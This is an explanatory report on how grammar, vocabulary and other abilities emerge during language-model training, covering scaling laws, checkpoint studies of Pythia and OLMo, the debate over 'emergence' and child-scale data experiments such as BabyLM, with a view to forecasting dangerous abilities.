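# How language abilities emerge as models learn from text, and whether dangerous abilities can be predicted

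## What it means for a language model to learn, and for an ability to emerge

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and much of what they can do, from writing grammatical sentences to writing working computer code, comes from training on this task. Developers don't program these abilities in by hand, so they find out what a model can do by testing it. Some tests have revealed abilities that smaller or earlier models lacked, which researchers often call "emergent". Emergent abilities matter for safety because some abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, are dangerous, and a developer who cannot predict when they will appear may not have safeguards ready.

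### Predicting the next token

Models read text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the phrase "apples grow on", a model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It might assign 60% to "trees", 2% to "the", and almost nothing to "verb". The calculation is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is many billions for large models.

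Training starts from random parameters. The training program takes a batch of text, checks how probable the model made each token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. It then repeats this with the next batch. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify this procedure but do not program in facts such as "apples grow on trees", though trained models do learn such facts.

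The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists the loss of Pythia-160M, a small public research model with 160 million parameters, at many points of its training. At the start the loss was 11.04, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It fell to 9.32 after 134 million tokens, 5.43 after 2.1 billion, and 4.71 after 4.2 billion. A loss of 4.71 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 110 tokens.

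Readings like these are possible because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at successive points in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pythia family as ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints from a training run of 300 billion tokens. Anyone can compare an early checkpoint with a late one.

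Two runs with the same design and the same text still produce different networks. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, including the starting parameters and usually the order of the text. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites experiments in which changing one starting parameter by about a ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all of them. That sounds fatal to prediction, but it need not be. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, compared three runs with different seeds and found that the loss on a given token dropped at much the same point in each. Networks can differ in nearly every parameter and still learn the same thing at the same time. (Whether they do so for whole abilities is a separate matter.)

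Pretraining is the long training run over a large body of text, and it produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given an exam question, a base model may answer it or may write more exam questions, since exam texts also continue that way. Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples such as conversations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes prompting a model by putting a few worked examples in its input, which leaves its parameters unchanged. These different methods make it harder to tell when a model gained an ability. If a base model fails a test and its fine-tuned version passes, fine-tuning may have created the ability or only brought out one the model already had.

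### The scaling law for text

Loss falls in a regular way as training text grows. For a model of fixed size, a simple formula describes the fall well:

L = E + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, ideally measured on text left out of the training set, and D is the number of training tokens. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. B sets its size, and β (beta) sets how fast it shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that remains however much text one adds.

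The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a longer version with a separate term for model size, A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. In the longer version, E represents only the unpredictability of language. Even the best reader cannot be sure whether "She ordered a" will continue with "coffee" or "taxi". When the model size is fixed, A/N^α is a constant and is included in E, so the floor in the short formula also includes the loss from whatever the model is too small to learn.

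Their fit put B at 410.7 and β at about 0.285. At those values, limited text adds 1.12 to the loss at one billion tokens, 0.58 at ten billion, 0.30 at a hundred billion and 0.16 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in text roughly halves the added loss, and the curve has no threshold.

The constants are less certain than the form of the equation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and got a β of 0.366 and a B of about 2,085, the latter with a very wide margin of error. At a billion tokens, the two versions nearly agree on how much limited text adds to the loss (1.06 in the replication, 1.12 in the original), but at a trillion they differ by almost a factor of two. The form is also still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. And D counts all tokens equally, although *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025)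 argues that a billion good tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy ones.

None of this seriously weakens the claim that average loss is predictable. But predicting L is not enough to predict any particular ability, because L is an average over every token in a large body of text, and very few of those tokens depend on whether the model can, say, multiply.

### Three kinds of "more exposure"

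When people say that an ability appears "with more training data," they may mean more tokens within one run, a larger data set, or a larger model that also trains on more text.

Comparing checkpoints shows how a model changes with more tokens within one run, but a Pythia checkpoint at 10 billion tokens is not quite equivalent to a model whose training was planned to end there. Developers shrink the nudges to a model's weights on a planned schedule, and the nudges are still large partway through a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this makes the loss at a mid-run checkpoint higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ended at that point.

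This confusion contributed to bad advice about how to use computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, used a single schedule for all its models. It advised developers with ten times more computation to make models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace that advice partly to the mid-run readings. They recommended increasing size and text in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, although Gopher was four times its size and had used the same computation on 300 billion tokens.

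To measure the effect of data set size properly, researchers have to train separate models of the same size, each to the end on a different amount of text. The scaling law also assumes that each token appears only once in training, which depends on the data set. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that 300 billion tokens is just under one pass through the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia, but about one and a half passes through the version without duplicates, which holds 207 billion. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same text. Repetition helped at first, but after enough passes the loss rose again, sooner in larger models. Their simplest correction adds a penalty proportional to the number of repeats times the ratio of parameters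 to distinct tokens. Training on more tokens can therefore make a model worse, which the formula L = E + B/D^β cannot represent.

Most of the industry's progress has come from training larger models on more text. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, compare two Google models, BERT from 2018 and PaLM from 2022. PaLM has about 1,500 times as many parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, up from BERT's 3.3 billion. PaLM is far better, but because model size and training text increased together, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

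The evidence of Wei and colleagues differs from all three because they plot abilities against computation and parameters. They leave out the amount of training text because many model families train every size on the same number of tokens, so only size varies within the family. A jump in ability between a small and a large model in such a family is therefore not evidence that either model's ability would have jumped during its own training. Wang and colleagues treated training steps, data and model size as separate axes in more than 110 runs, and found that average loss followed the same kind of curve along each. But an individual ability could still arrive gradually along one axis and abruptly along another.

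### What "emergent" means

In its weakest sense, "emergent" describes anything a model learned that nobody programmed. CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent by this standard. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, records the same usage, for whatever develops implicitly during pretraining. Rogers and Luccioni suggest the plainer word "learned".

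They also consider a much stronger reading, in which nothing in the training text could have produced the ability. They know of no demonstrated case. Demonstrating one would require a method for finding all the relevant evidence in the training text, beyond exact copies of test questions, and no such method existed when they wrote. ChatGPT's plausible (and often illegal) chess moves look less mysterious given how many chess games are on the web. This seems right, but it is an argument about where abilities come from. A model that could exploit software flaws would be just as dangerous if we knew it had learned to do so from published security reports.

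The most quoted definition, from Wei and colleagues, counts an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Whether an ability meets this definition depends on how much effort goes into getting it from smaller models. Rogers and Luccioni point to studies in which small models, given extra help, showed abilities that had seemed to require large ones, and Wei and colleagues accept that better training text could lower the size at which an ability appears. Havlík imagines a case in which developers had only ever built large models, which would have the same abilities, but nobody could call them emergent by this definition.

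Suddenness is a further condition. CSET notes that Wei and colleagues left it out of their formal definition while plainly intending it. It is relative to the spacing of measurements, and Rogers and Luccioni complain that commonly used models leap from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion to more than 150 billion with nothing in between. (Whether the benchmark jumps that Wei and colleagues collected are products of the scoring is a dispute in its own right.)

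A sudden change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. A skill may also grow slowly for months and still surprise everyone because nobody tested for it. Whether a change is predictable always depends on who is forecasting and what evidence they have.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would like to return the word to complexity science, where it requires neither abruptness nor surprise. A system has emergent properties, on their account, when a shorter description in terms of a few large-scale variables predicts its behavior and the details underneath stop mattering. Engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. The authors call the move to such variables coarse-graining, and they list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold in cases of emergence:

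- the system reorganizes as it grows
- it passes through a critical transition
- it uses compressed internal representations
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities
- what it gained on one task carries over to others

Showing that an ability has emerged in a language model requires looking inside the network, because test scores alone cannot settle the matter. "Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" sets this strict standard because language models are what it calls "knowledge-in" systems, whose structure comes from a complex environment (here, an enormous body of human text) through adjustments to each separate part. "Knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, get their structure from simple parts following simple rules. If training installs an ability piece by piece, a jump in performance is little evidence of emergence. Similarly, a computer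 program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, but the sudden change is not emergence. The paper finds even the better candidates for emergence unconvincing. One is a network that trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, which another study described as a large collection of rules of thumb.

Havlík is more willing to call neural networks emergent. He suggests that they fit the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition, under which nobody can derive what the whole system will do except by running it. Rogers and Luccioni also accept that a broad philosophical notion of emergence fits language models, but add that it fits a simple network for classifying the sentiment of a text equally well.

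Havlík sees emergence as the reason forecasts are so hard, while Krakauer and colleagues think real emergence would make them easier, much as engineers can design bridges without using quantum mechanics. A developer who wants warning of a dangerous ability has a narrower concern, which is whether the next model will have an ability that smaller or less trained models lacked and that earlier results did not predict. This is the most useful sense of "emergent ability" for that purpose.

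### How the axis changes what looks sudden

Suppose a model's score on some test rises from 10% to 90% between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token training run. This timing is realistic, since Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models began to favor correct word forms before 100 million tokens, and that this preference leveled off somewhere between one and ten billion.

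On a chart of the training run 30 centimeters wide with a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of tokens, the whole rise fits into the first centimeter, about 3% of the run, and looks like a cliff. If the same data are plotted on a logarithmic axis that starts at one million tokens, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the rise takes up 11 centimeters and looks like a gentle slope, because the number of tokens grows a hundredfold during the rise.

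The effect reverses for abilities that appear late, which look more sudden on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. GPT-3 models' accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. That range covers a little over one tenfold step on a logarithmic axis, but 93% of a linear axis that ends at the largest model.

The appropriate axis depends on who needs the warning. Training processes tokens at a roughly steady rate, so for someone monitoring a run, the linear axis is close to calendar time. If the 300 billion tokens took 30 days, the hypothetical ability would go from nearly absent to nearly complete in one day. Someone planning a series of models, each trained on three times as much text as the last, would see the same rise spread over four or five models.

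Either observer also needs measurements from the period when the learning happens. Pythia has enough early checkpoints to show word forms being learned. OLMo 3, a more recent open model whose base version trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, has no released checkpoints from around the point where that learning should begin, so no plot can show when it starts, whichever axis is used.

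## How grammar and vocabulary develop during one training run

A model early in training can't follow instructions, so researchers can't ask it which of two sentences is correct. Instead, they give it the start of a sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect continuation. Repeating this across checkpoints shows when the correct continuation becomes more probable than the incorrect one, and by how much.

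Shirin Abkenar and colleagues did this with 27 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. In one test the model sees "I love", and the researchers compare "books." with "book." The period matters, because "I love book" could be the start of "I love book clubs". If a continuation takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each calculated given everything before it:

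log P(continuation | start) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

There are 32 tests of this kind: 12 for verbs, 11 for nouns and 9 for pronouns.

### Word forms

Averaged over the tests, the Pythia curves are flat at first, begin rising before 100 million tokens, and level off between one and ten billion. By then the correct form is about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect one. The smallest and largest Pythia models start at about the same point. The rise looks gradual in the paper's plots, which use a logarithmic axis.

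OLMo 3 ends with a similar preference but levels off later, between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Part of the delay may come from OLMo 3 making half as many parameter updates for the same amount of text. It reads about 4.2 million tokens per update, and Pythia reads about 2.1 million. The two models also differ in design and training data, and nobody has separated the effects of these three differences.

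Thirty-two sentences are very few, and some are doubtful ("She loves his." is odd but possible English). The standard test of this kind, BLiMP, is far larger. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each pair differing in one point of grammar, with a check that people agree on the answers. *CxMP* (2026) applied BLiMP to checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. The models solved roughly 80% of it by about 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two points after that. This fits the OLMo 3 dates well, so the hand-made test's small size probably did not distort the timing much.

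Its individual results are much less trustworthy. After "Smiles indicate", the Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "happiness", but the one with 6.9 billion preferred "happy". Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call this U-shaped learning, and suggest that mid-sized models do worse because they absorb more casual web text. However, when they tested five models of GPT-2, an older design, that differed only in their random seeds, three failed a verb test that the other two passed. Their comparison used a single run for each Pythia size, so the 6.9-billion model's result may be due to chance.

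A model can also pass many of these tests without knowing any grammar, as long as it has seen "I am" more often than "I are". One pair of tests is harder to pass this way. The model should prefer "sees you." after "He", but "see you?" after "Does he". A model that looked only at the word "he" would tend to choose the same verb both times. The two smallest Pythia models failed to prefer "He sees you."

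### When word representations settle

Models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured how closely a word's vector at each checkpoint matched the direction of its final vector. In Pythia, this similarity started rising well after one billion tokens of training and leveled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it leveled off at about two trillion. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before word meanings.

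That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The measurement compares each vector with its own final state and doesn't test meaning, so it must reach a perfect match at the end of any run, whatever the model has or hasn't learned. It also leveled off about a third of the way through both runs, which was 100 billion tokens for Pythia and two trillion for OLMo 3. If learning meanings took a fixed amount of text, those token counts should have been similar. Leveling off at the same fraction of the run suggests that the measure partly tracks the schedule of shrinking updates. The climb looks sudden, as the paper describes it, on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it takes up much of the first third of the run.

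The researchers also tested the models on two word puzzles, which come closer to testing meaning, and the models did badly. In one, the model had to pick three very different words from a list of ten. There are 120 possible triplets, and at the end of training the ten most varied received about 10/120 of the total probability, as they would if the models chose at random. On one list, OLMo 3 learned to favor the most varied triplet, while the Pythia models did not. The researchers attribute this to OLMo 3's much larger training text, but other differences between the models could also explain it. In the second puzzle, the model had to find a word that goes with three clues, such as "chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high". Pythia and OLMo 3 gave "rock" a higher probability than "chair", apparently echoing the first clue.

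### From word frequencies to longer context

Models learn a good deal while the word-form curves are still flat. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, each with a different seed and text order, and saved 222 checkpoints of each run. After 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of the models' output was "the", commas and periods. After 33 million, they repeated stock phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". By 330 million tokens, a model could complete "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life", and by 33 billion, the models could write several coherent sentences in a row.

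To see what drove this progress, Chang and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of simple counting methods. The simplest method uses only how often each token occurs in the training text. The next uses how often one token immediately follows another, and the rest use longer sequences of up to five tokens. The models' predictions were closest to those based on single-token frequencies after about 33 million tokens of training. They then came closest to those based on pairs, then triples, then sequences of four and five. After that, the models began making predictions that none of these methods could produce.

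Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, had already observed the shift from word frequencies to word pairs in four kinds of network, two of which were not transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models). *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extended the finding to other architectures, data sets and model sizes, and suggests that next-token prediction may itself cause this order. The models for the two non-transformer architectures were small and trained on only about two billion tokens, so the claim is best supported for transformers.

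These stages cast doubt on the early date for word forms. After 134 million tokens, Pythia-160M has a loss of 9.32, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 11,000 tokens. At that point it has learned very little about English beyond which words are common. If it assigns a slightly higher probability to "books." than to "book.", the reason is more likely to be frequency than grammar. It is therefore safer to date the learning of word forms to the leveling-off between one and ten billion tokens than to the first rise.

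### Single words and sudden changes

Chang and Bergen also measured when the model learned individual words. They took 611 words from a standard checklist of young children's vocabulary and collected up to 512 occurrences of each from text left out of training. At about 200 points in the run, they measured the model's average loss on each word. They counted a word as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached.

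A word's frequency in the training text accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in these dates. The words "a", "and" and "the" were among the first the models learned, and "giraffe" and "popsicle" were among the last. The dates and the S-shaped curves fitted to each word use a logarithmic scale of training steps. On a linear scale, the curves for common words would look much steeper.

The models' predictions of some words got worse before they improved. Random guessing gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, which is higher than the actual frequency of a rare word like "lollipop". As the models learned word frequencies, their loss on "lollipop" rose above the level of random guessing, while their average loss fell.

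Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, object that Chang and Bergen looked only at places where a word occurs. By that standard, a model that predicted "the" everywhere would seem to have mastered "the". They defined nine measures, some of which also cover places where the word doesn't belong, and tracked them in small models trained on three data sets. The measures gave different learning curves, and some curves never settled, which made it hard to say when a word was learned. Ficarra and colleagues count a word as learned when its score stops changing much between neighboring checkpoints, which doesn't measure how quickly the word was learned. How sudden word learning appears therefore depends on the measure as well as the axis.

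The clearest sudden changes are in single tokens at particular places in a text. Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million of these tokens over training steps on a logarithmic scale, and saw abrupt drops and rises that were not visible in the average. They identified 269 tokens that the models had badly forgotten during training but predicted very well by the end. For 92% of these, the loss had jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered, which means the model had temporarily given the correct token less than a fifth of its earlier probability.

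These jumps were not random. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Since each run shuffled the text differently, no particular passage could have triggered the changes, and the mix of text stayed the same throughout. Chang and colleagues infer that the models had to reach a certain state before they could learn some things. This is a reasonable inference, although they did not identify what the state was. (The best-known candidate for an abrupt change of this kind involves induction heads, which form at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the experiments that Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, summarizes.)

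Simple features of the text, mostly word frequency, explained 78% of the variation in when a model learned a token, but only 27% of the variation in how much it forgot. An earlier run of the same model predicted forgetting much better, but a developer training a new and larger model has no earlier run to use.

### A claimed phase transition in a tiny model

Hong and Hong (2025) make the strongest claim for sudden change in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as boiling. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate a sample of text and counted how many of its strings were words from the training text and how many were not.

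Between about steps 230 and 250 of 600, several measures changed direction together. The number of different non-words peaked and then fell sharply. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the model began to write "you" where it had written "y" and "yo". Correct words also became more evenly spread through the text. Across windows of 21 words, the variance in the number of correct words divided by the mean fell below 1, the ratio expected if correct words were scattered randomly. These changes are visible on a linear axis, while the loss fell smoothly.

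Hong and Hong plot the change on a linear axis and it still looks abrupt, which answers the common objection that only logarithmic plots make it look that way. Their measures agree, but this is not the independent confirmation they take it to be, because every measure comes from the same samples of text and all of them should change once a model starts writing longer strings. The peak in non-words needs no special explanation, since longer strings can be wrong in more ways.

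Their scoring could also produce a jump. A string counts as correct only if every character is right, and the authors list a setting in which the model always writes its most probable character, where a tiny shift in probability can change the output completely. Even so, the growth in the number of different correct words is spread over steps 250 to 400, a quarter of the run. They show that the loss can change smoothly while a model's writing changes fairly quickly, but they have not shown a phase transition.

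### Missing checkpoints and single runs

Even for Pythia, the timing is approximate, because Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested only three of its checkpoints between one and ten billion tokens, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 6.3 billion, and the next was at 27 billion. For OLMo 3, the first checkpoint they used after the untrained model was at about four billion tokens.

Other public models have similar gaps. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that checkpoints from the middle of training are rare, and that those of the small SmolLM2 models start comparatively late. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracked a family of English constructions through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and found that the model learned them along broadly similar paths. The available checkpoints for Ettin, another family of models, were eight or nine billion tokens apart, and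 the learning curves were noisier and less consistent. If Ettin learned word forms as early as Pythia did, most of that learning was over by the first checkpoint.

Most of these models also come from one run per size, so nobody can tell whether an odd result is due to the model's size or to that particular run. *PolyPythias* (2025) addressed this for Pythia by adding 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This suggests that the broad timetable of grammar learning depends little on the seed, but developers of very large models can seldom afford ten runs to check whether a surprising ability is specific to one run.

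### Abilities that decline

More training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Michaelov and Bergen (2023, *Emergent Inabilities?*) tested Pythia models of eight sizes on 12 multiple-choice tasks, at eight checkpoints from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. On five of the tasks, scores fell as training continued, and they fell faster in larger models. Two of the five were versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a popular misconception.

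Another of the five was Memo Trap, where the model must end a famous quotation with the wrong word. For example, it is told to write a quote ending in "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that has never learned the proverb has no tendency to write the usual ending, "fonder". Scores therefore decline as a side effect of the model getting better at predicting text, and models may repeat the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA for the same reason.

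Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse than smaller ones, so five out of 12 doesn't show how common such declines are. On a task called Resisting Correction, which requires copying a text with its mistakes intact, only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse, and they describe its drop as relatively sudden. But each checkpoint they tested comes after twice as much training as the one before, and the step from 128 to 256 billion tokens alone covers over 40% of the run. The drop may have been quite gradual, even if it looks abrupt on their logarithmic axis.

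A base model can also keep improving with more pretraining while its fine-tuned version gets worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the OLMo-1B base model improved steadily up to three trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, though, the three-trillion checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a standard test than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion one. *EvoLM* (2025) reports a milder effect in separate models trained on different amounts of text. Past a certain point, extra pretraining brought little benefit after fine-tuning and might have done harm. Safety tests of chatbots usually examine the fine-tuned model, so relying on a smooth curve for the base model can be misleading.

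*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed much larger models during training: OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with up to 70 billion. In some of its tests, the examples in the prompt contradicted a habit the model had memorized. One such test labeled positive reviews "negative" to see whether the model would do the same. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following the examples and following the habit. On these tests, a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently did better than one at 4.9 trillion.

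These reversals would appear on any choice of axis, since stretching an axis changes how steep a curve looks but not whether it rises or falls. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the reversals. Michaelov and Bergen advised repeating every relevant test whenever a model receives more training, even if its overall performance has improved. The same applies to tests for dangerous abilities, since a reassuring result at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

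## How much text a model needs: experiments with limited data, and the comparison with children

Pythia's curves show when a model learns grammar during training on 300 billion tokens, but not how little text it would need. To find that out, researchers train models on small collections of text. Many limit the amount of text to roughly what a child hears. Children learn to talk after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train even modest open models on trillions.

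### BabyLM and its grammar test

BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to build the best model from a child-sized amount of text. One track allows at most 10 million words and another at most 100 million. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) equates 100 million words with what an English-speaking child has heard by about age 12. The call for the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), offers participants a 100-million-word collection. It contains about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and most of the rest is adult conversation.

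The word limit applies to distinct text, so a model can train on the same 10 million words many times. Early rounds did not limit this repetition, and entries that used more computation tended to win. Since 2025 the organizers have capped the total number of words, including repeats, at 100 million in the smaller track and a billion in the larger, which usually means ten passes through the text.

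Most entries are tested on BLiMP, the set of sentence pairs on which OLMo 2 scored about 80%. One pair is "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Guessing would score 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* compares entries from the first three rounds with related models. The best of them, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Guessing would score 50%, so a tenth of the text was enough for 31 of the 36 percentage points the model gained over guessing.

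The 81% figure needs a caveat, because the same paper also lists GPT-BERT at 71% for 10 million words. The difference is probably due to how many times the models repeated their training text. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) point out in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* that the original GPT-BERT models exceeded the ten-pass limit. Versions that kept to the limit scored 71.7% with 10 million words and 79.3% with 100 million, so about three quarters of the progress still came in the first 10 million words. An older family, MiniBERTa, scored 59%, 73% and 80% at 1, 10 and 100 million words. The first tenfold increase in text added 14 points, and the second added 7.

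GPT-BERT also has an advantage over ordinary chatbots' base models because it is partly trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-2, which only predicts the next token, scored 66% and 75% when trained on the same two amounts of text.

### What a good BLiMP score leaves out

The human baseline comes from 20 paid raters, who each judged 335 pairs. Individual raters agreed with the answer key on close to 90% of pairs, and their pooled judgments matched it on 96%. The retrospective analysis uses the individual figure because the competition does, but suggests that the pooled figure may be more accurate. The best BabyLM model scores within a few points of the individual figure and ten points below the pooled one.

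Critics object that the comparison favors models, because a person can reject "Mary like her bike" without seeing the correct version, while a model only has to rank the two. A sentence's probability also depends heavily on its meaning, although pairing sentences that mean the same thing removes much of that effect.

A more serious problem is that BLiMP tests core grammar that appears in almost any text. Linguists who doubt that children learn grammar from exposure alone usually base their argument on rare constructions. GPT-2 models scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and 69% after 50 million. They scored barely above chance on forming questions at every training size tested.

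One experiment tested whether a transformer could learn how English forms questions from 9.6 million words of conversation with children. To turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, English speakers move the "does" of the main clause to the front. A learner could instead pick up the cruder rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, which would produce "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Most questions that children hear fit both rules. The transformer followed the English rule in only 26% of the test sentences.

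Desai and Nair found something similar for sentences such as "What did the student make?", where "what" belongs after "make". They altered the internal states of BabyLM models and found signs that the models use partly shared mechanisms for different sentences of this type. The models needed far more text than children do to develop these mechanisms. Children are sensitive to the pattern at about 18 months.

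Much of the training text isn't what children hear, but that difference may not explain the models' shortcomings. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Across the studies that the retrospective analysis reviews, more child-directed speech sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference.

### Simple stories, and whether grammar comes first

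*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) limited the variety of the training text, whereas BabyLM limits the amount. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with under 10 million parameters trained on these stories wrote several paragraphs in nearly perfect grammar, while models at the time with about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

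Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the small models' stories the way a teacher would, for grammar, consistency with the story's opening, and creativity. Grammar scores leveled off earliest in training, and even small models did well on them. Consistency and creativity took longer to improve and required larger models. This is good evidence that large models need much of their size to handle the breadth of ordinary text, not to form sentences. It is weak evidence about learning from few words, because the training stories contain hundreds of millions of words. The creativity grades also reflect the preferences of GPT-4, which wrote many of the training stories.

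Models don't always learn grammar before word meaning. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens of either speech to children, adult conversation, general British writing or Wikipedia. To test verb meaning, they checked whether the models chose "sit" over "try" in sentences such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool". To test grammar, they checked whether the models chose verbs that agreed with their subjects, including when another noun came between them, as in "the painter in front of the waiter enjoys". The models became good at choosing the verb with the right meaning before they were reliable on agreement, and the gap was widest for those trained on speech to children.

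This contradicts TinyStories less than it seems to. Agreement across an intervening noun is a hard test of grammar, while a model can get "sit" right simply because the word often appears near "stool". Padovani and colleagues also found that models chose verbs accurately only in the kind of text they had trained on, so the test probably measures familiarity with the phrasing as much as meaning. Grammar and meaning each include several abilities that models learn at different times, so a model can pass an easy test of one before a hard test of the other.

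### Training on one family's conversations

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) tested how much a model could learn from what a particular child hears. The study used recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. Software transcribed the speech of 20 English-speaking families, and the researchers trained models on each family's transcripts, on mixtures of them, and on the full set. The largest family contributed about 725,000 tokens, only about what a child hears in a month, and the full set contained 2.8 million.

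Grammar improved even at this scale. On Zorro, a test like BLiMP that uses words children commonly hear, the larger of two GPT-2 models averaged 55% when trained on data from a single family and reached 67% when trained on data from all 20. The correlation between its judgments of which words have similar meanings and people's judgments rose from 0.05 to only 0.15. On two other tests, it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its score went from 50.1% to 50.5% on COMPS, which tests whether a model extends a category's properties to its members, and stayed at about 50% on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge about the physical and social world.

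Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families scored several points apart, and Feng and colleagues looked for the cause among 175 features of the transcripts. Their conclusion that quality matters as well as quantity may be true, but the evidence is thin. With 175 features and only 25 sets of text, some features will match the scores by chance, and several of the leading ones, such as the number of words the child spoke, largely measure quantity. Changing only the random seed also moved scores by about as much as many of the differences between families.

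They also checked whether a word's probability under the models predicted the age at which children start to say it. This probability was no better a predictor than the word's frequency. Children start saying "ball" long before many words that they hear more often, so something other than frequency must affect when they start saying a word.

### Children's accelerating vocabulary

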